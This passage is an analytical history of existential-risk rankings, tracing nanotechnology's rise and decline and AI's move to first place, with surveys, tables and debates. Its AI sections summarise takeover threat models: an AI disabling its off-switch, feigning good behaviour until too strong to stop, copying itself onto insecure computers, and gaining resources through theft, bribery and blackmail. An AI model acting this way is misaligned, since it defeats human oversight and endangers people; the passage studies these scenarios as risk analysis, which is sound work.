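*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought these worries to readers of the magazine *Wired*. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he was not an opponent of technology. He worried about self-copying in general, which he thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would all make possible. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or organism can multiply after its release. Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction also tended to require scarce materials or large facilities, while the new ones might require only knowledge. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that it would give individuals powers that only states had held.

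He rejected Drexler's shield because it might malfunction like an overactive immune system and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. He also doubted that shields against engineered organisms or robots could be ready in time. That left what he called relinquishment, an agreement to stop developing the most dangerous technologies. His precedent was the United States, which gave up biological weapons partly because others could easily copy them. He admitted that verification would be harder for technologies with large commercial markets, since inspectors would need access to private companies. The Register (2000) reported on the essay in March, mentioning grey goo and the proposed inspections.

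Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions about intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better response. In 2002, Bostrom also doubted that a ban could prevent every breach, and he pointed out that with self-copying weapons a single breach could be fatal. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he thought that in an extreme case a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused to regulate assemblers would be justified. He counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous replicators and good defences. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

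Not everyone who wrote about these risks put nanotechnology first. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, discussed runaway replicators and collider accidents, but he treated the misuse of biotechnology by individuals or small groups as a nearer danger. He gave present-day civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100 and didn't divide the risk among causes. His estimate isn't comparable with Leslie's 30%, because civilisation could collapse without humanity coming close to extinction.

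### Bostrom's list of 2002

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach a more advanced stage he called posthumanity. In a "shriek", they or their successors reach it, but only in a narrow and mostly undesirable form. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses what makes it valuable. The table lists all eleven bangs in his order.

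| Place | Cause of sudden extinction | Bostrom's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Weapon easier to build than defence; unstable arms races |
| 2 | Nuclear war | Huge arsenals remain; effects on climate uncertain; survivors might not last |
| 3 | Shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans live | Follows from an argument about future computing power |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Mistaken goals combined with the power to carry them out |
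| 5 | Genetically engineered pathogen | A virus could combine long latency with high mortality |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo) | Careful engineering could prevent it, but military pressure might not allow such care |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Nobody should assume that the list is complete |
| 8 | Physics disasters | Apparently impossible on current theory, but physicists keep finding unexpected phenomena |
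| 9 | Natural disease | Travel, food trade and crowded cities help disease spread |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A real but very small risk |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Technology would probably be able to counteract it in time |

Bostrom stressed that the order was rough, and he gave no probability or time frame for any entry. His only overall estimate was that putting the chance of an existential disaster below 25% would be "misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. That figure covers all four groups and also has no end date. The broad pattern is more informative than the exact places. Apart from the simulation, the top six are all human technologies, while disease and asteroids are near the bottom. Bostrom left out supervolcanoes and supernovae as too unlikely to cause extinction, although both kinds of disaster had appeared in Leslie's catalogue.

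The simulation entry shows how easily the order can change. Bostrom had recently argued that if future civilisations run very large numbers of simulations of people like their ancestors, then most such people are simulated. A reader who isn't persuaded can delete the entry, and superintelligence then moves up to third even though the reader's opinion about AI hasn't changed.

Fourth place also understates the risk that Bostrom saw in superintelligence, because it covers only sudden extinction. Superintelligence appears again among the shrieks as "flawed superintelligence", a system that takes over the world and carries out faulty goals. A related shriek involves a human mind copied into a computer, which makes itself superintelligent and rules in its own interest. Another is a repressive world government, which could arise if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose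 its goals. Bostrom thought the shrieks had "substantial probability". Nanotechnology leads the ranking of sudden extinctions but has no entry of its own outside the bangs, so AI might have led a ranking of all existential risks. It is impossible to tell without probabilities for the separate entries.

Bostrom also considered combinations of risks. For example, a superintelligent computer copy of a human mind might quickly perfect designs for nanotechnology. If it used them to kill everyone, the disaster could be counted under either heading.

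### The Oxford survey of 2008

Six years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the results of an informal questionnaire from a conference on global catastrophic risk held in Oxford that July. Participants gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. The table shows the medians. The last column is the extinction median divided by the median for at least one million dead.

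| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 million dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | about 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | about 7% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | about 3% |
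| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | under 0.1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Overall risk of extinction | – | – | 19% | – |

As in the 2022 tournament, the ranking differs between columns, and here it differs almost completely. For disasters that kill at least a million people, natural pandemics rank second of eight risks and superintelligent AI ranks seventh. For extinction, AI ties with nanotechnology weapons for first place and natural pandemics fall to seventh.

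The median estimates for AI killing a billion people and for AI causing extinction are the same, which suggests that respondents expected a serious AI disaster to be hard to stop. They thought a natural pandemic was very likely to kill a million people but very unlikely to kill everyone.

These ratios are only indicative, because the two medians in each may come from different respondents. Suppose three respondents put the chance that AI kills at least a million people at 5%, 10% and 50%, and the chance that it causes extinction at 5%, 0.1% and 10%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 5%, so their ratio is 50%, but the individual ratios are 100%, 1% and 20%. Likewise, the tie at 5% doesn't mean that a typical respondent thought AI and nanotechnology weapons equally dangerous.

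The categories also overlap, so adding up the column would count some disasters twice. "All wars" presumably includes nuclear war and any war that states fight with nanotechnology weapons, yet its extinction median is lower than the one for nanotechnology weapons alone. Respondents may have been thinking of terrorists when they estimated the risk from nanotechnology weapons, or they may not have checked their answers against one another.

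The estimated risk from nanotechnology accidents was a tenth of that from nanotechnology weapons. Bostrom's list has a similar gap, with malicious use first and grey goo sixth. Drexler himself had publicly played down accidents. The Foresight Institute's press release *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) publicised a paper that he wrote with Chris Phoenix to answer what it called an "overactive fear" of grey goo. The later decline of the grey goo scenario therefore doesn't by itself explain why nanotechnology weapons also fell in the rankings.

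The survey's design raises more serious doubts. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers from the medians, but some participants may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. If one participant in five did so for nanotechnology weapons, counting those blanks as zeros would lower the median to the 37.5th percentile of the recorded answers. The effect would be largest for technologies that some participants thought impossible, which probably included nanotechnology.

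Sandberg and Bostrom also chose the risks in advance. The form had two rows for nanotechnology and none for climate change, asteroids or a totalitarian world government. Several participants wrote in climate disasters and totalitarian government, but Sandberg and Bostrom reported no medians for these. The survey therefore can't show where climate change would have ranked in 2008, or how many participants would have mentioned nanotechnology unprompted. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned of unpacking bias, a tendency to give a higher total when a question splits a risk into named parts. Bostrom had ranked nanotechnology first in 2002 and then helped to write the questionnaire, so the survey isn't a fully independent check on his list.

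### Why nanotechnology rose

Part of nanotechnology's rise between 1996 and 2002 is only apparent, since Leslie never ranked his dangers. But part of it is real, because he put grey goo so far in the future that nanotechnology could hardly be a leading danger for the next few generations.

No discovery about the hazard coincided with nanotechnology's rise to the top of the lists. Drexler's argument about self-copying machines was already ten years old when Leslie published his book in 1996. Freitas's study, the main technical work of the period, made accidental grey goo look slower and less likely, and it gave no reason to think that malicious use had become more dangerous since Leslie's book.

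Expectations about the pace of technology changed, at least for Joy, who is the best single source because he changed his mind twice and explained why. He read Drexler in the 1980s and spoke about the ethics of nanotechnology at a conference in 1989. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book, and by 2000 he expected the breakthrough to assemblers within about 20 years.

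But molecular electronics uses single molecules as parts of circuits, which doesn't require an assembler, a machine that can position molecules at will, let alone one that can copy itself. Joy expected the new circuits to be so profitable that investment would flow into every kind of nanotechnology. That was a reasonable guess about funding, but weak evidence that assemblers could be built, which other scientists disputed. His alarm came only partly from expecting them sooner. When he reread Drexler's safety proposals, some of them also seemed naive to him.

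There is also some evidence of community focus. In April 2001, Bostrom presented an early version of his paper to members of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded in the 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. Bostrom also thanked Freitas and Joy for comments or discussions. People who had spent years thinking about nanotechnology were likely to tell him more about it than about other risks. But he thanked Leslie too, and he may have gone to the Foresight Institute because he was already worried about nanotechnology, so we can't tell from the acknowledgements who persuaded whom.

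Popular culture is a weaker explanation. Michael Crichton based his novel *Prey* on grey goo, as University of Toronto Magazine notes, but the book appeared in 2002, too late to have inspired a paper whose first version dates from 2001. The novel might have made the danger more familiar to the people who answered the survey in 2008. Bostrom had warned of a "good-story bias", which makes dramatic scenarios seem more probable than dull ones, and this bias may have affected how people judged the risk from swarms of tiny machines.

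The best explanation for nanotechnology's rise is that timelines shortened and a small group of writers already took Drexler's argument seriously. The evidence for the shorter timelines is mostly one man's account of a conversation about circuits. Bostrom gave no date for assemblers, and he said a proper estimate would have to address, among other questions, whether superintelligence would arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

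## Why nanotechnology dropped out, 2003 to the present

In 2008, nanotechnology weapons tied for first place in the Oxford survey. Ord's 2020 table had no separate row for nanotechnology, only a row for other man-made risks. Michael Aird, who compiled the database of estimates under the name MichaelA, remarked that year that nanotechnology had been among the most discussed existential risks until about 2010. He added that people had discussed it less since then, with little public discussion of why.

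### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was the best-known critic of Drexler's assemblers. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that a machine that builds with atoms would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler objected in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces that letter and three more that the two men exchanged.

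Drexler wrote that assemblers would position reactive molecules, not single atoms. When two molecules react, their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so an assembler wouldn't need to hold each one. Enzymes also work without fingers to hold each atom, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells.

Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but he argued that they need water, and that a machine that works in water can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that, Smalley wrote, "has eluded us for centuries".

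Drexler answered that he had in mind something more like a factory. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as solvents and random motion do in ordinary chemistry. Most unwanted reactions wouldn't happen, because the machinery would keep molecules away from those they weren't meant to react with. He thought that with well-chosen ingredients, each device could carry out around a million operations a second, about as reliably as a computer switches. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, because the right one requires all their atoms to move along a particular path. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be "very, very short".

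By the end, Smalley and Drexler were disagreeing about how long that list was. A short list might allow a few useful products but not a machine that can copy itself. Smalley did not think calculations could settle the question, and few of the relevant experiments had been done. He had shown that much of Drexler's proposal was unproven, but he had not proved his claim that assemblers could not work.

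In a 2005 debate at Nottingham, which Moriarty helped to publish, a speaker called the machines inside living cells a "tremendous existence proof" of a radical kind of nanotechnology, then asked whether they also prove that Drexler's version is feasible. They show that molecular machines can build precise products, but not that stiff, dry machines can build almost anything cheaply.

Both men were also arguing about research money. Smalley had campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme and, according to Baum, thought talk of dangers threatened public support for it. Drexler thought false reassurance would eventually cause a backlash. He also argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent.

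### Two official reviews

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* in July 2004. The report was dismissive of machines like Drexler's, finding nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that they could be built. However, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that only two pages of the report dealt with the idea. Those pages cited the Drexler–Smalley correspondence, one paper that Drexler co-wrote and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. Most of the report covered other matters, such as the safety of nanoparticles.

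The United States carried out a more careful review. A law of 3 December 2003, two days after the Drexler–Smalley exchange appeared, ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly could make materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as they do when water freezes. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that making materials and devices by self-assembly was feasible, since manufacturers were already doing it. The committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether any process could build complex systems with molecular precision.

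Simple self-assembly could not reliably build large objects, because it has no way to correct mistakes. If each part had a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in the wrong place, an object with ten million parts would come out perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories sort parts and correct errors, and Drexler's machines would have to do the same. To make large objects, they would also need to run very fast and waste almost no energy.

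The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it wrote that the speed, error rates and efficiency of the systems he proposed "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Researchers could model the structures on a computer, but building them would require tools that did not yet exist. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket travel, which came about half a century before rockets reached space, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

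Experimenters had made some progress. One group had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, and another had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The committee called these experiments slow and very difficult, and it recommended funding more work to test the theory.

An inconclusive review is a weak reason to drop a risk. Suppose a respondent to the 2008 survey assumed that assemblers were possible and gave nanotechnology weapons the median 5% chance of causing extinction. If the review had persuaded this person that there was only a 50% chance that assemblers were possible, the estimate would have fallen to 2.5%, still above the survey's median for engineered pandemics.

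The timing fits even less well, because Smalley's attack and both reviews came out before the 2008 survey, which still ranked nanotechnology weapons joint first. Some respondents may not have read them, and scepticism can take years to spread. But the technical dispute doesn't explain why interest fell after 2008 in particular.

### Desktop factories

Drexler himself changed his description of the danger. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that copy themselves in the wild, and that a factory with fixed nanoscale parts would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler summarised the paper for general readers and called grey goo an "obsolete distraction". He wished he had earlier described a bulky desktop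 factory with "no more mobility than a desktop printer".

This weakened the case for grey goo in two ways. Nobody would create a runaway replicator as a by-product of ordinary manufacturing, and manufacturers would have no commercial reason to design one. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix said that each deliberately designed machine would have to carry a factory, a small computer, and equipment for gathering and processing material, and still be too small for anyone to clean up easily. Phoenix nevertheless thought it likely that someone would eventually try to build one.

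The factory design still allowed the exponential growth that had worried earlier writers, because one factory could build another. If every factory made one copy a day, a single factory would become about a billion in a month. The owner could then switch them all to making weapons. Phoenix suggested these could include mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance. Open Philanthropy guessed that the technology might lead to new drones and make uranium centrifuges much easier to produce. Like Bostrom, Phoenix worried about easy attacks and pre-emptive strikes.

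Drexler proposed building factories that could make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This might stop a private owner from misusing a factory, but it would not help against a government that designed its own factory.

Drexler had an interest in calming fears of grey goo, since he wanted governments to fund nanotechnology, but the same article warned about deliberate misuse. His change of mind should have affected the estimate for accidents most, and that was already far below the one for weapons. However, grey goo was much better known than the weapons scenario, and people who associated nanotechnology mainly with runaway replicators could easily have concluded that Drexler had withdrawn the whole warning.

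### A change in the word

Drexler had popularised the word "nanotechnology" for machines that build with molecular precision. Governments defined it much more broadly, as almost any work at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, including Smalley's work on carbon nanotubes. In his 2003 letter to Smalley, Drexler said he had started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. "Atomically precise manufacturing" is a later term for much the same thing.

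Congress funded nanotechnology under the broader definition, appropriating about $21.8 billion between 2000 and 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*. The New Atlantis (2004), a journal of technology and society, claimed that when lawmakers discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had Drexler's version in mind. Little of the money went to that version, atomically precise manufacturing. Phoenix estimated in 2014 that the world spent about $1 million a year on it, while the US budget for 2015 alone gave nanotechnology more than $1.5 billion. By then the broader meaning was well established in official use, and the National Academies' *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2016) described the field's promise in terms of "new materials and structures".

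Phoenix thought this was partly deliberate. He told GiveWell that leaders of the US nanotechnology programme and its trade association opposed Drexler's version because they feared that its perceived risks would lead to the whole field losing its funding. He also said that scientists working on Drexler's version had begun to face career limits in the mid-1990s. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield whom Open Philanthropy also interviewed, attributed the slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the science. Phoenix had a stake in the neglected version, so his account of his opponents' motives should be treated with some caution, but it fits what Baum reported about Smalley in 2003.

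The change of meaning could affect a ranking even if nobody reconsidered the original danger. Someone who hears "nanotechnology" and thinks of sunscreen or stain-resistant trousers will give it a very low chance of ending humanity. The 2008 survey specified "molecular nanotechnology weapons", so comparing it with a later list is valid only if both refer to the same technology. The new meaning also made it harder to recruit researchers. Open Philanthropy heard that academics who studied the ethics of nanotechnology did little work on the version that might be catastrophic.

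### Time to prepare

Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, its scientific adviser. Drexler and Phoenix thought that with substantial investment and agreement on a method, a dangerous or transformative form of the technology might be possible within a decade. The other three thought it was further off. Nobody has really tested the ten-year forecast, because the large, coordinated effort it depended on never took place.

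The interviewees largely agreed that anyone who watched the field closely would be extremely unlikely to miss a sudden advance, unless a government did the work in secret. They disagreed about how plausible such a secret programme was. Phoenix told GiveWell that one might need as little as ten years, and that it would have to hire physicists and chemists, but not the most famous ones, so people might not notice that they had stopped publishing.

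Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, was more confident that people would notice. He expected a long period of development with clear signs, and thought that even if a programme were secret, informed people would probably see that relevant academics had gone quiet. He made this case in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022), written for the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy still listed how much warning there would be as an open question.

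A long warning period is a good reason to delay work on a risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. Suppose hazard A has a 5% chance of causing extinction, all of it in the 2080s, and hazard B has a 1% chance, all of it in the next ten years. A is more likely to end humanity this century, but a funder might sensibly start with B. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the expected warning signs as a reason why people may be able to reduce the danger later without working on it now. If enough funders and advisers reason like this, few people will study the hazard, and it may disappear from lists of likely catastrophes even though nobody has lowered its probability.

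### Nanotechnology as a weapon for AI

Meanwhile, writers on superintelligence had begun using nanotechnology in their own arguments. Bostrom had connected the two in 2002, and in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) he argued that humanity would face less total risk if superintelligence came first. A well-designed superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas a world that developed nanotechnology first would have to survive the dangers of both.

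With invented numbers, suppose superintelligence carries a 30% risk of extinction and nanotechnology a 10% risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it and then a 70% chance of surviving superintelligence:

1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37%

The result depends on the risk from superintelligence being the same whichever technology comes first. If a delay gave researchers time to cut that risk from 30% to below about 22%, having nanotechnology first would be safer. Nanotechnology might instead shorten the time available, since Snodin expects it to make powerful computers cheaper. Still, anyone who accepted Bostrom's argument had a strong reason to work on AI, because making superintelligence safe would also deal with nanotechnology.

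In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, described how an AI might develop molecular nanotechnology. The AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, then emails the DNA sequences for them to laboratories that make them to order. It pays someone to mix the products, or tricks them into doing it. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that follows instructions and builds better machines, until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined this might take about a week.

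*AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a more lethal version, in which "diamondoid bacteria" live on sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. They closely resemble the airborne replicators Freitas analysed in 2000. The grey goo scenario therefore persisted, but with an AI making the replicators, so a ranking that included it would probably count it under AI.

The same thing happened with Phoenix's weapon. In 2014 he described mosquito-like machines as a danger from nanotechnology. That year Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* described an AI using hidden nanofactories to produce mosquito-like robots and attack people everywhere at once. Although the weapon and the deaths are much the same in both cases, Bostrom's scenario belongs under AI rather than nanotechnology.

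Critics doubt that an AI could take this route so quickly. In a 2023 article on diamondoid bacteria, titotal argued that research on building diamond-like structures mechanically had produced little, and that even a very capable AI would need a long programme of experiments. The National Academy of Sciences had similarly noted in 2006 that people can model a stable structure without knowing how to build it. Yudkowsky thinks a far more intelligent system could learn much more from existing data and from each experiment. He also presented the 2022 scenario as a minimum for what an AI could do, so an AI that found nanotechnology impractical could still use a different weapon.

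Part of the early stage has since become easier. AI systems such as AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to its developers and to David Baker, who designs new proteins. But when Snodin reviewed the field in 2022, nobody had used protein structures to position molecules for assembly, which he considered perhaps the first step on that route to atomically precise manufacturing. Predicting or designing a protein is much easier than designing a set of proteins that work together as a programmable factory.

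Yudkowsky's reply also helps to explain the lack of interest in whether nanotechnology is feasible. Its feasibility is crucial to anyone who ranks it as a separate hazard. But people who expect a superintelligence to find some way to kill everyone see nanotechnology as only one example, so showing that it can't work would hardly change their estimate of the risk from AI.

### How much was evidence

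Joy had expected the breakthrough to assemblers by about 2020, but it didn't come. Snodin guessed in 2022 that researchers had made perhaps 10% of the progress needed for atomically precise manufacturing in the previous 35 years. At that rate, the rest would take another 315 years. The slow progress should have lowered estimates that assumed an early arrival. It is weaker evidence about what a well-funded effort could achieve, because few people were trying to develop the technology.

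Snodin also gave rough probabilities for "advanced nanotechnology," his term for atomically precise manufacturing and other methods with similar power. He stressed that all of these probabilities were unstable guesses.

| Question | Snodin's guess in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Drexler-style manufacturing, with a wide range of cheap products, is possible in principle | 5–25% |
| Advanced nanotechnology of any kind is possible in principle | 20–70% |
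| Median arrival date, if it is possible | 2110 |
| It arrives by 2040, before transformative AI | 1–2% |
| It arrives by 2040, after transformative AI | 3% |

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The first two rows show that much of Snodin's confidence rests on methods other than Drexler's, so a reader persuaded by Smalley might reject Drexler's design and still take the broader hazard seriously.

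These guesses are compatible with a substantial risk this century. A median date of 2110 implies a bit less than a 50% chance of arrival by 2100 if the technology is possible. Taking the middle of Snodin's range, a 45% chance that it is possible, the overall chance of arrival by 2100 is about 20%. If its arrival carried a 5% risk of extinction, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total risk would be 1%. That is a fifth of the 2008 survey's median for nanotechnology weapons, but equal to its median for nuclear war, which has stayed on the lists.

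The number of people working on the subject fell much closer to zero. Snodin estimated that, at any given time over the previous five years, his community had the equivalent of zero to 0.5 full-time researchers thinking about nanotechnology strategy, and that the Foresight Institute added another 0.2 to 0.6. 80,000 Hours credits him with an estimate of about one full-time person in 2022, which is near the top of the combined range. He thought that $10 million to $100 million a year was going to work fairly well directed at advanced nanotechnology, at least ten times Phoenix's figure for 2014. The two men may have counted different projects, but there is no sign that existential risk researchers stopped paying attention because development had stopped.

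Evidence can therefore explain why nanotechnology fell from first place to somewhere in the middle of the list. Its near-disappearance is due more to neglect. Some of that neglect was deliberate, since a small community with more urgent problems can reasonably wait for warning signs. Classification explains part of the rest. Snodin reached his 3% estimate by multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that AI would then lead to it by that date. He invited readers to substitute their own figures. Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 80% gets 16% instead of 3%, and would probably count any resulting catastrophe under AI.

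## AI moves to first place, 2003 to 2020

In the 2008 Oxford survey, superintelligent AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the likeliest cause of human extinction. By March 2020, when Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, AI ranked first alone. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at 1 in 10, slightly more than his figures for all other risks combined. AI rose to first place because of an argument about goals and power that was essentially complete by 2014. Large language models, the text-producing systems that most people now associate with AI, had little to do with the rise. GPT-3, which showed how much such systems could do, came out two months after the book.

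### From goals to extinction

Three works did the most to develop the argument. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which also contains the protein scenario above, explained why an AI might improve very quickly. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, also from 2008, that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to behave in similar and dangerous ways. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas into a single case.

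Bostrom begins with the orthogonality thesis, his claim that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. In his best-known example, an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would help it find better ways to make paperclips, but wouldn't give it a reason to change its goal.

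Ord expects an AI capable of taking over the world to understand that people wanted something different, but researchers don't know how to build a system that would respond to this discovery by changing its own goals. He makes this point in his chapter on AI, which the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces. He is replying to sceptics who have joked that such an AI would be clever enough to see that nobody wanted it to take over.

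The orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligence could have bad goals. Ord explains why he expects them in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book. In reinforcement learning, a leading approach to general AI, a system learns to act in whatever way earns it the most reward. Designers can write the rule for rewards themselves or have the system infer one from human behaviour. Writing a rule is easy for a video game, which already has a score. Human values are too complicated to write down, and nobody can yet infer them fully from behaviour. People also disagree with one another and change their minds. Ord therefore expects any early attempt to leave out something important, and the same omission could do more damage in a more powerful system.

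Omohundro showed why an AI's exact goal might hardly matter. He argued that, unless its designers were careful, a robot designed only to play chess would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of these would help it win more games. An invented example shows that this doesn't require fear or a survival instinct. Suppose an AI makes one item a day, earns a point for each, and could run for 1,000 days, but its operators plan to switch it off after 100. If it can disable the switch by giving up ten days of production, it can expect 990 points instead of 100.

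An AI with a goal of only 50 items would have no obvious reason to touch the switch. Bostrom replied that even a limited goal might not be safe, because the AI could never be completely certain it had succeeded and might keep using resources to recount the items. His reply assumes the AI will act on even the smallest gain in certainty, so it applies less well to an AI that stops when it is sure enough.

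Speed matters because people could correct a slow-moving system's mistakes. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements, the process dies out after about ten in total, including the first. If each leads to 1.1, the process can continue until something else stops it. A small change in the average can therefore determine whether improvement dies out or accelerates, and researchers might not notice they were close to the threshold.

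Bostrom expressed the same idea as a formula:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement

In Bostrom's formula, an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Once the AI does most of the work on itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty rises as fast as its intelligence, it improves by the same amount each year. If the difficulty falls as its intelligence rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The formula doesn't determine which of these would happen, and Bostrom had no measurements of difficulty that could settle it.

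The last part of the argument is about what a superintelligence could do to people who stood in its way. An AI that expected them to interfere would have a reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop. In one scenario Ord described, it would then hide thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, take over millions more, and get money and human helpers through theft, bribery and blackmail. Criminals have already done each of these things. After that, it might design new weapons or manipulate world leaders, which Ord admitted is more speculative.

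An AI could cause extinction without being hostile to people. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". An AI that turned farmland into factories would kill people as a side effect. Unlike a disease, it could also look for survivors in remote places if it expected them to cause trouble. That is why so many estimates rank AI much higher for extinction than for lesser disasters.

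### Objections and replies

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is one of the fullest attacks on the idea of rapid self-improvement. He points out that good ideas usually become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress may also be limited by its slowest part. If experiments that couldn't be sped up took a tenth of AI research time, infinitely fast thinking would make the whole process only ten times faster. And in areas such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance.

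Defenders of the argument can reply that chips did keep improving, because the number of researchers kept growing. An AI that could do research could supply more researchers by running more copies of itself. Diminishing returns also don't show where progress stops, and a slowdown that began far above human ability would be little comfort. Ord mentions that change could also be sudden if a company moved an AI onto thousands of times as much hardware.

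Thorstad's objection still counts against the scenario in which an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable before anyone can react. If improvement takes decades, people may see smaller failures first and learn from them. That helps only if the failures are visible and companies are willing to stop, so someone who expects slow progress could still think the risk is substantial. The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008. He expected improvements to spread among many firms and systems, as they usually do in an economy, so that no single project would overtake the rest of the world. Ord's chapter also allows for something similar, in which people gradually hand over more and more power to AI systems.

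Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of The Precipice*, questioned whether intelligence brings power at all. Human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who gained control over much of the world. Fodor replied that none was the greatest mind of his generation, and that they gained power by winning loyalty and taking over existing institutions, which a system without a body might find difficult. This is a good objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity and assuming that whoever has more of it will automatically win. It is less effective against Ord's scenario of millions of cooperating copies of an AI, which would have the large-scale cooperation that Fodor considers decisive.

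Fodor also objected that Ord's argument assumes a system that tries to maximise something. People often settle for what is good enough or follow habits, and a future AI might do the same. Ord partly agrees. He said in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* that he would worry much less about AI that only answered questions, if nobody could or would turn it into something that pursued goals. The disagreement is then about what companies will choose to build, which neither Omohundro's nor Bostrom's reasoning can settle.

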